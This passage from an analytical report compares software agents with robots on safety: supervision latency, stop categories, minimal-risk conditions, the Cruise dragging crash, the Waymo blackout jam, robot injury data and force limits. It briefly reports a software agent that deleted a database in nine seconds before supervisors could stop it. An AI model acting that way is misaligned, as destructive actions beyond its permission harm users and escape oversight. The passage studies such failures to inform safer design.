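### Why a person cannot veto a fast collision

People often propose human approval as the remedy for an AI system's mistakes. This works well for code because a programmer can leave a proposed change overnight and read it in the morning, and the change has no effect in the meantime.

Suppose someone steps out half a meter in front of the robot from the earlier example. If the robot does not brake, it hits them in half a second. Braking takes 0.25 m, so the robot has to start braking within a quarter of a second to avoid contact. A supervisor would have to see the person, understand the danger and press a button in that time, which nobody can do reliably. Even an automatic system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would be slightly too late, though it would cut the speed at impact from 1 m/s to about 0.45 m/s.

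Asking for approval before each movement doesn't solve this, because approval takes time. If a supervisor spends 30 seconds checking a planned movement, the image used to plan it is 30 seconds older when the robot moves. The robot must then look again, and if the scene has changed, the supervisor has approved a movement for a situation that no longer exists.

Human approval works better for decisions that stay valid for a while, such as which rooms the robot may enter, how fast it may go and which objects it may handle. It also works when the robot is slow. In the SenseNova team's trials on real robots, an operator held an emergency stop throughout. When a robot deliberates for 90% of a run, its operator has plenty of time to think between movements. Faster models would remove much of that time and make this kind of supervision harder.

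### Static scenes and fast software

Many robot tasks have no urgent deadline. In the same trials, Astra was slow but succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects, because the objects stayed where they were. It failed all 11 attempts at inserting plugs, although a plug and a socket on a table do not move either. That task requires precise control of contact, which Astra would not gain if its surroundings paused.

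A robot's own condition can change even when nothing around it moves. On one machine, repeated grasping heated a hand to 62 °C, the limit Astra had set for itself, and interrupted the attempt. On another, an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. A robot holding something heavy has to keep its motors working even while it pauses, and a humanoid also has to keep its balance.

Some software leaves less time to react than any robot. An automated trading program can place an order in less than a millisecond, which is shorter than one update of a humanoid's balance controller. Prices move while the program computes, so its decisions also go out of date, and it trades too fast for a person to approve each order. Ordinary software agents can also act before their supervisors can stop them, as when one deleted a database in nine seconds.

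Premise 4 is therefore true of the physical world in general, but it does not reliably distinguish robots from software. It matters more whether the system, or a person watching it, can respond before the situation changes in a harmful way. A robot arm sorting blocks behind a fence can wait for a slow model, unlike a trading program. Software does have an advantage in that its operators can often add a waiting period, such as by holding a payment until someone checks it. A robot's operators can slow the robot down or keep people out of its way, but they cannot pause a physical event such as a glass falling.

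## Stopping safely after a fault

If a coding agent starts deleting the wrong files, its user can end the program. This may leave the job half done, but the deletions stop, and the remaining files stay as they are while the user works out what to do.

Stopping a robot is harder than stopping a software agent because the robot has momentum, gravity acts on it and on anything it holds, and nearby people and vehicles keep moving. Stopping can itself cause harm if the robot falls over, drops something or blocks a road. Designers therefore have to choose how and where a robot will stop before a fault occurs.

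### Ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the motors powered while they bring the machine to a halt, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt and leaves the motors powered.

Cutting power immediately needs the least working equipment, so it is still possible when the robot's computer has crashed. But it gives up all control over how the machine comes to rest. A category 1 stop is smoother, but the motors and their controller must keep working until the machine has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the motors can keep holding up a load, but a faulty controller could also make them move again.

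The right response to a fault depends mostly on whether the machine has a safe resting state, one it can stay in without power and without endangering anyone.

| Machine | If the power goes off | Usually the better stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with an empty gripper | Brakes lock the joints | Cut power at once |
| Wheeled base on a level floor | It rolls briefly or brakes, then stands | Brake, then cut power |
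| Arm holding a hot pan | The pan hangs in the air, or the gripper lets go | Put the pan down, or keep holding it under power |
| Car in a live traffic lane | It stands where other cars may hit it | Drive out of traffic first, if the way is clear |
| Walking humanoid | It falls | Stand still or kneel, then cut power |

A fixed robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but if it has pinned someone's hand to a table, locking its joints keeps the hand trapped.

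### The minimal-risk condition

When a vehicle or robot cannot continue its task, it should reach a minimal-risk condition, which is the stable state with the lowest risk available. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. There it means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, describes a maneuver for stopping safely. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². At that limit, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 160 meters. The car needs working brakes, steering and sensors throughout.

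A minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest possible risk. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that J3016 requires only a stable stop and states that it is not a safety standard. A car that stops on a railway crossing might therefore qualify. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition needs a minimum standard, and notes that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition".

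### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system enters a safe state when a part fails, without relying on that part. For example, many robot arms have brakes that springs push closed and electricity holds open, so the brakes close when the power fails.

This works only if a safe state is immediately available. A car on a highway and a humanoid in the middle of a step both need a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a fault at least long enough to reach a safe state. Every function that the stop depends on needs a backup, so the machine must have a second power supply, a second computer that can carry out the stop, enough working sensors to see where it is going, and another way to brake and steer. It must also detect the fault and switch to the backups in time. The backups have to be independent, because two computers that share a battery will both shut down when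 the battery fails.

The robotaxi company Cruise sorted its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained, and listed five states in a report filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault, full driving ability | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then return for repair |
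| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pull over at the roadside and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while a backup system steers away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The more driving ability the car loses, the less choice it has about where to stop. In state 5, it may stop in traffic, which is why fail-operational design is meant to preserve enough ability for the car to stop somewhere better.

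### Robots that fall without power

A humanoid has this problem even in an empty room. If its legs went limp, hips 0.9 meters above the floor could hit it in as little as 0.43 seconds, the time for a free fall from that height. Someone standing beside the robot would have little chance to move away.

Agility Robotics gave an earlier version of Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories, a category 1 stop. When someone presses the emergency button, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This method cannot work if the battery or a leg motor has failed, unless the robot has a backup. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers are working on control methods for hardware failures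 and falls, but the use of safety standards lags behind the technology.

Stopping safely is difficult partly because most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands stably by itself, as IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, notes in a report on humanoids. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, a stage at which national standards bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion in about mid-2028.

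The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would not cover a humanoid in a family kitchen, although ISO points to other standards for robots in non-industrial settings. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular workplaces.

Agility unveiled a new humanoid, Digit 5, in September 2026. Earlier models had to work behind physical barriers, but *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company designed this one to work near people without barriers. When its sensors detect someone close by, it can move away, stop or sit. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

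Lowering the body gives the robot a resting state that it lacks while walking. A kneeling robot has less far to fall and needs less effort to stay stable, so cutting its power is much less dangerous. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes a similar sequence in which the robot recognizes a person and then powers off parts of itself. This protection depends on recognizing the person in time. The video shows the response but not how often the robot would miss someone behind a shelf. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels.

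### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside stopped at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which struck her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

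The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit the woman, which reduced its speed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before its final stop.

The second movement was meant to reach a minimal-risk condition. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose whether to pull over or stay still after a collision based partly on where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, traced the wrong choice to two errors.

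The first error was that the software placed the woman beside the car instead of in front of it, because the laser sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only her raised leg just before the impact. It therefore recorded a side collision, for which the programmed response was to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The second error was in the map, which mislabeled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of the mislabeling, the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

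Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The car's system of five states responded only to malfunctions, so it was of no use at first. A backup computer with the same sensor data, map and software would probably have made the same choice. The dragging ended because the woman's body resisted the car, and one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

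Better use of the available information could have prevented the second movement. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it.

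Koopman also recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. Workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited, they could probably have kept it from moving.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that, with its update, the car would have remained stationary. But a stationary car can block traffic. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favored quick pullovers because stranded robotaxis had already drawn public criticism for doing so.

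### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which operated about 1,000 robotaxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog developed.

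Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stood with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross the intersection, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during the peak of the outage. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., so some stopped more than once.

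A remote assistance system that copes with small outages can fail in a large one. Waymo told city officials that it has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes two minutes, so they can answer 35 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly have to wait, but at 50 the queue grows by 15 a minute. After ten minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait more than four minutes.

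Smith also observed stopped robotaxis blocking one another, and suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's software handles each car separately.

San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews called to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots.

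Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Three cases out of 1,593 stops is a small share, but the city's agencies say, in comments filed by SFMTA, that their records cannot give a complete view of how the cars affected emergency response. Delaying a single ambulance can also matter more than delaying hundreds of shoppers.

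Pausing for confirmation at a dark intersection is a cautious choice for a single car, and it delays other drivers by a minute or two. When hundreds of cars do the same, they can block the routes that emergency vehicles need. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this harm, because it depends on how many cars stop and how many people are available to help them.

The outage also shows the limits of Koopman's advice to wait for remote help. Waiting makes sense after a collision, because collisions are rare and seldom happen to hundreds of cars at once. A dark traffic light is much less serious for each car, but a power cut creates hundreds of them at once. A company can therefore depend on remote help for safe stops only if it has enough staff for the busiest hour, or if its cars can reach an acceptable place without help. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane, in a way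 that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of J3016's scale, where a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car must be able to reach a minimal-risk condition by itself.

Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars no longer need to request confirmation at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes one cause of the queue, but a mistaken instruction would reach every car at once.

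Other causes can produce similar jams. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. On July 4, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). A car with an empty battery cannot follow an instruction to pull over.

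The same could happen with robots indoors. Suppose a warehouse has 150 humanoids that kneel whenever a person comes near. If a fire alarm sent workers running, the kneeling robots might block the aisles people needed to get out. The designers would also have to consider where the robots kneel.

### Why a stop is not a rollback

Stopping a robot can prevent further harm, but it can't undo earlier harm the way aborting a database transaction undoes earlier changes. If the Cruise car had stayed still after its first halt, the woman would not have been dragged, but she would still have been under the car, injured by two collisions. Keeping the car still did help afterwards, when emergency responders asked the remote workers not to move it until they had freed her. In the power outage, removing the stopped cars reopened the streets, but the ambulance had already been delayed by 40 minutes.

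## How robots injure people, and how their bodies can limit the harm

How badly a robot hurts someone depends on its speed, weight and strength, what it is holding, and whether the person can move away. Accident records confirm premise 5 of the argument, that physical errors can injure people, but they also show that most such injuries are minor and that a robot's body greatly affects how serious they are.

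### Deaths and injuries at work

When the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan had a fault on January 25, 1979, Robert Williams, 25, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. As Posch (2026) recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The machine kept working for half an hour before anyone found him.

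This was the first robot-related death in the United States, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne found 41 deaths involving robots in federal records of workplace deaths from those 26 years. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases, and in 32 it hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

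The true number is probably higher, because Layne found the cases by keyword and some records contain little detail about the machine. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, as Business Insurance reports in *Robot safety works both ways*. The two counts differ probably because the definition of a robot differed. NIOSH's web page *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), last updated in October 2026, still cites Layne's study.

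Most injuries are far less serious. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) examined 1,076 claims in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work. Six workers could never work again, and their claims made up about half of the total cost of $8.3 million. One other worker died. About a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts, rather than for being hit by a robot. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped.

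Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

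Most of the machines in these records were conventional industrial robots, which repeat programmed movements. The records therefore show what injuries a strong machine can cause, but not how often a robot controlled by a foundation model would cause them.

### Humanoid incidents in 2025 and 2026

On November 12, 2025, a kindergarten group visited a science museum in Xiangyang, China, to watch a humanoid robot made by Unitree. The mother of a five-year-old girl, who later watched the security video, told Yicai that the robot approached under staff control, took two steps, raised a leg and spun, and that its foot hit her daughter in the mouth while the girl was standing still (*5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元*, 2026). The girl lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches.

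*宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that, according to local authorities, staff were rehearsing the show and had misjudged the safe distance. The family and the museum's contractor settled in August 2026. Much of the dispute was over who should pay for years of further treatment. The girl's adult teeth should still grow in, but the kick left a scar that five laser treatments had not removed, so the settlement is compensation rather than restoration, in the terms used earlier.

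On June 1, 2026, another humanoid, probably a Unitree G1, kicked a boy in the stomach at a public show in Urumqi. The video spread on Reddit under the title "Robot goes rogue and kicks child" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports that the robot was performing a programmed kung fu routine and that the organizers said the boy was not seriously hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* adds that there were no clear barriers between the robot and the children, and that nobody has established the exact cause. A child standing too close to the robot during a fixed routine would be enough to explain the kick.

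Other incidents have similarly ordinary explanations. In February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 meters tall left its preset path at a show in Chengdu and knocked over and bruised an older person, according to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes an incident in Tianjin to a programming or sensor error, although it uses the word "attacked". An AI system wrote both OECD summaries, so they are weak evidence about the details.

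None of these reports says a foundation model was controlling the robot. Staff were controlling the Xiangyang robot and the Urumqi robot was following a program, so a smarter model would not have prevented either kick. A fence would have prevented both, and a slower or lighter leg would have done less damage.

### Impact and clamping

A robot can hurt someone by hitting them or by trapping them. In an impact, the body part is free to move, so the robot pushes it away and the force lasts only a fraction of a second. In clamping, the body part is caught between the robot and something solid, such as a table or wall, and the force lasts as long as the motors push.

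Most of the recorded deaths involve clamping. In Layne's data, 25 of the 41 workers who died were caught in or compressed by equipment, and only five are listed as struck by an object. In 1984, for example, a worker at a die-casting machine crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. Posch notes that the worker apparently thought the back end was safe.

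ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets limits for contact between robots and workers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, now includes its content. The 2016 limits for clamping are 140 newtons (N) on the chest or hand, about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, 110 N on the abdomen and 65 N on the face. The limits for a brief impact are twice as high, except on the face and skull, where the specification allows no impacts.

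Pressure has separate limits because the same force does more harm through a sharp edge than through a flat surface. Researchers based these limits on tests in which they pressed on 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The limits are therefore cautious for adult workers, but they were not meant for young children in public places such as museums.

### How fast a robot may move

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats a collision as two masses meeting with a spring between them. The spring represents the give in the person's body. If *m*_H is the effective mass of the body part and *m*_R is that of the robot, the reduced mass is

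μ = (1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R)⁻¹.

When the two meet at relative speed *v*, the energy that goes into compressing the spring is *E* = ½μ*v*². A spring of stiffness *k* that reaches a force *F* has absorbed *F*²/(2*k*). Setting these equal gives the highest permitted speed:

*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*).

The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. A light arm with 12 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load has an effective mass of 7 kg, and a heavy arm with 200 kg of moving parts and a 20 kg load has an effective mass of 120 kg. For the chest, the specification gives an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an impact limit of 280 N. For the hand, the figures are 0.6 kg, 75,000 N/m and 280 N. In an impact with the chest, the reduced mass, which combines the effective masses of the robot and the chest, is 6.0 kg for the light arm and 30 kg for the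 heavy one.

| Contact | Light arm | Heavy arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 0.73 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 1.38 m/s | 1.32 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table | 0.19 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

The last row extends the model by treating the hand as immovable, so μ equals the robot's full effective mass. It uses the clamping limit of 140 N and assumes that the motors stop pushing on contact. If they don't, even a very slow arm can exceed the limit.

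The heavy arm has 17 times the effective mass of the light one, but it may still move about half as fast near someone's chest. Once a robot is much heavier than the body part it hits, extra mass makes little difference, because the body part moves away. Even an infinitely heavy robot would be allowed to touch a chest at 0.28 m/s, and for a free hand, the robot's mass hardly matters. Light construction helps most when the person can't get away. For a trapped hand, the light arm may move four times as fast as the heavy one.

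The permitted energy is also small. For the chest it is about 1.6 joules, roughly what an apple has after falling one meter.

### Crash tests

In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (2007), Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested how well such reasoning applies to heads by driving a 14 kg robot arm into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 m/s. They measured the Head Injury Criterion, a score that car safety engineers calculate from how sharply and for how long the head accelerates. The score was about 25, and in European car crash tests anything below 650 counts as a very low risk.

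The group later repeated the tests with industrial robots, the largest of which weighed more than two tons. The score leveled off with heavier robots, as the formula for reduced mass predicts. The group concluded that a robot of any mass moving at 2 m/s is unlikely to cause a life-threatening injury to a head that is free to move. But a blow at that speed can still break bones in the face, which the score does not measure, and a large robot can kill someone whose head is trapped.

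The tests also showed that collision detection does little to soften the first blow of a fast impact. When something hard hits a head, the force peaks within a few milliseconds, before the robot can detect the contact and slow down. The severity of that blow depends on the robot's speed and construction. Detection is much more useful against clamping, because a robot that detects the contact can stop pushing or back away.

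### Designing a less dangerous body

*A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues) lists hardware and software that can reduce the harm from robots controlled by foundation models. Most of these methods lower one of the quantities in the formula, and each has a drawback.

Low gearing makes a robot arm easier to push back. Gears let a small motor move a heavy arm, but a gearbox with ratio *N* multiplies the motor's torque (turning force) by *N* and its inertia by *N*². If the spinning part of a motor has an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m², a 100:1 gearbox raises this to 1 kg·m², which feels like an extra 4 kg at the end of a half-meter arm. With a 10:1 gearbox, it feels like 40 grams, but the motor has to produce ten times as much torque for the same lift, so it must be larger and uses more power.

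**Series elastic joints** have a spring between the gearbox and the limb. In a sudden collision, the spring flexes, so the person feels the mass of the limb but not the inertia of the motor behind it. The robot can also calculate the force on the joint from how far the spring has stretched. However, a springy arm wobbles and is harder to position precisely. The spring may also add little protection if the arm is already light. Haddadin and colleagues found that softer joints would barely have reduced the blow in their head tests, because the arm's joints were already flexible enough to keep the motors' inertia out of the impact.

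**Variable-stiffness joints** can be stiff for slow, precise work and soft for fast movement. They usually need a second motor in each joint, which adds weight and parts that can fail. A spring in the joint can also release its stored energy suddenly and swing the limb faster than the motor alone could.

**Tendon drives** use cables to move the joints from motors that can sit in the torso, much as muscles in the forearm move the fingers. This takes heavy motors out of the limbs. But cables stretch, rub and wear out, which makes the robot harder to control and maintain.

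Padding on a robot's arm spreads the force of a collision over a larger area and makes the contact less stiff. Foam with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m would cut the combined stiffness of foam and hand to a quarter of the hand's alone, which would double the permitted speed. The foam has to compress by about 11 millimeters, so thinner padding would bottom out. Thick padding also traps heat from the motors and is hard to keep clean.

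A robot with weak motors cannot press hard, and a power limit also restricts how quickly it can build up speed. However, such a robot can't lift much. Designers can instead install strong motors and limit their torque and power in software, but then the protection depends on that software working.

Kojima and colleagues also describe artificial skin that senses nearby people. Like other sensors, it can help a robot avoid a collision, but if it misses someone, it doesn't reduce the force of the collision.

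### What a gentle arm can still do

Force limits assume that the robot touches people with something blunt. If an arm presses a knife tip with an area of one square millimeter against someone with 20 N, the force is far below the limit for any body part, but the pressure is 2,000 N/cm². The specification's highest pressure limit for clamping is 300 N/cm².

*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes DLR experiments in which a lightweight arm held tools such as a knife, a screwdriver or a needle. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue. An arm that detects the contact and stops can make the wound shallower, because soft tissue gives it more time to react than a skull does. It would still be safer not to let the robot carry a knife near people.

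Hot liquids are harder to guard against. A liter of boiling water weighs only a kilogram, so any kitchen robot strong enough to be useful could pour it over a child. Limiting the arm's force or speed would not prevent this, so safety again depends on which actions the model selects, or on a rule against carrying hot liquids.

Useful work also requires force. Holding up a 15 kg load takes about 147 N, which is more than the limit for clamping a hand, so a robot strong enough to help someone out of bed can also crush their fingers. The robot could limit its force whenever its hands are empty, but it would have to detect reliably when they are.

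### Why size matters for humanoids

A humanoid can also hurt people by falling on them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that small humanoids give people a false sense of security. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies both its mass and its energy at a given speed by eight. Making it 50% larger multiplies the energy by about 3.4. A leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold when the robot's size doubles, so a larger robot may also need proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass.

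In a fall, the increase is steeper. The energy released is the robot's weight multiplied by the distance its center of mass drops, so doubling every dimension gives eight times the weight and twice the drop, or sixteen times the energy.

Brooks is also concerned about how humanoids keep their balance. When one starts to tip, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to recover. If it falls anyway, the legs keep swinging and can hit anyone nearby. A reader suggested cutting the power during a fall, but Brooks replied that the limbs would still be moving, "like an axe falling on you". Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot.

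A commenter on the essay, apparently from Digit's maker, Agility, accepted that humanoids needed to be physically separated from workers for now. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for an industrial robot that did not need this separation. Brooks was skeptical of the timeline, but about a year later Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people.

Makers of lightweight home robots have addressed the problem mainly through design. NEO, a home humanoid that 1X put on sale in October 2025, is about 1.68 meters tall but weighs only 30 kg. Tendons move its joints, and a soft polymer structure covers its body. The G1 is only about 1.3 meters tall and weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kg), as Prada notes. Enlarging a G1 to NEO's height would roughly double its weight, to about 65 kg. Brooks's calculation is correct for a larger copy of the same robot, but a maker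 can design a tall robot to weigh less.

Sunday Robotics avoids the risk of a legged robot falling by putting its home robot on a wheeled base that stays upright without power. Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels for similar practical reasons, though wheels cannot climb stairs.

Even a light humanoid can do harm when it falls. A fall that lowers NEO's center of mass by 0.8 meters releases about 235 joules, roughly 150 times the energy limit for a chest impact based on the specification's figures. The floor and the robot would absorb much of that energy, and the soft cover would spread out some of the rest, but parents would still have good reason to keep a crawling baby away from it.

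### Limits that do not depend on the model

A light arm with weak motors cannot crush someone's chest, even if the model controlling it misunderstands an instruction or follows a malicious one. Restricted permissions limit software agents in a similar way. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete the records, and one with a $50 spending limit cannot empty a bank account. In both cases, people can limit the worst outcome of some errors without predicting what the model will do.

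A software update can raise a torque limit or widen an agent's permissions, but it can't make a 30 kg robot heavier. Permissions are still useful because they can rule out specific actions, such as deleting customer records. A weak motor limits force in the same way whether the robot's hand holds a sponge or a kettle, so a home robot needs rules about what it may pick up as well as a body that cannot hit hard.

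Premise 5 is true, but the risk varies too much between robots to justify the same restrictions for all of them. A 70 kg humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil has several ways to seriously injure someone, while a light wheeled robot that folds towels has few, even if the same model controls both.

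## When physical mistakes can be corrected and retried

Premise 3 is that software agents can retry cheaply and robots cannot. In September 2025, the roboticist Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, gave a strong argument against the second half of it in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Patel had asked why household robots would not take as long to arrive as self-driving cars. Levine's answer can be set out in five steps:

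1. In many manipulation tasks, where a robot handles objects, it can make a mistake and then correct it.
2. A corrected mistake still completes the task, so the owner gets a folded shirt anyway.
3. The correction also teaches the robot how to avoid the same mistake next time.
4. Driving rarely allows this, because the mistakes themselves have serious consequences.
5. Robots can therefore start with a narrow range of useful work and learn from it as the range grows.

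Levine points out that nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone, but many people would let a child wash the dishes without constant supervision, even though dishes can break. He adds that physical errors can be easier to notice than a chatbot's. Someone who gets a wrong answer may never find out, while a badly folded T-shirt is obvious.

Levine concedes that some manipulation is safety-critical. For those tasks, he relies on the common sense of large models to guess what would happen on a slippery floor without a robot having to fall first. This part of his argument is weaker than the rest because the guess has to be right the first time.

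The comparison is also with driving rather than software. It shows that robots can often retry, but not that they can do so as easily as a coding agent, which can start again from a perfect copy of its files.

### Four kinds of manipulation failure

How much a retry costs depends mainly on what the failure leaves behind.

| Failure | State afterwards | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp | The object is still in place | Try again at once |
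| Dropped soft object, such as a shirt | The object is intact but somewhere else | Find it, pick it up and continue |
| Jammed part, such as a plug stuck at an angle | The part will not move, and more force may damage it | Back out and realign, often with a person's help |
| Spill or breakage | Material has spread or is beyond repair | A person cleans up and replaces the loss, if anyone can |

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot that can correct some of its mistakes when assembling cardboard boxes. The sheets sometimes stick together, so the robot picks up several and has to put the extra ones back. It can also refold a box after a mistake. In the espresso test, however, an attempt counts as a failure if the robot spills the coffee or drops the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the grounds.

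A failure can become harder to correct if nobody fixes it in time. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that small early errors may stay hidden until the robot makes contact with something much later. For example, a robot making espresso may pick up the portafilter at a slightly wrong angle and have no trouble until it tries to lock it into the machine. Repeating the insertion won't correct the angle, so the robot has to redo the grasp. Physical Intelligence describes a related problem, in which a small mistake puts the robot in a situation unlike its training examples, where it is more likely to make a bigger one.

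Whether a robot can recover also depends on how it responds to the error. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at regular points during each attempt, then returned to those points and tried different responses. In 14 of 66 failed attempts by one vision-language-action model, there was some point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it froze, let go of anything it was holding and drew back before the model resumed control. In the other 32, neither response gave the robot an even chance from any of the points tested.

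The script was not always an improvement. In a test with noise added to the arm's movements, the robot could recover from 50 of 51 failures by carrying on, but from only 43 by using the script. A robot therefore needs to match its response to the failure.

### The arithmetic of retries

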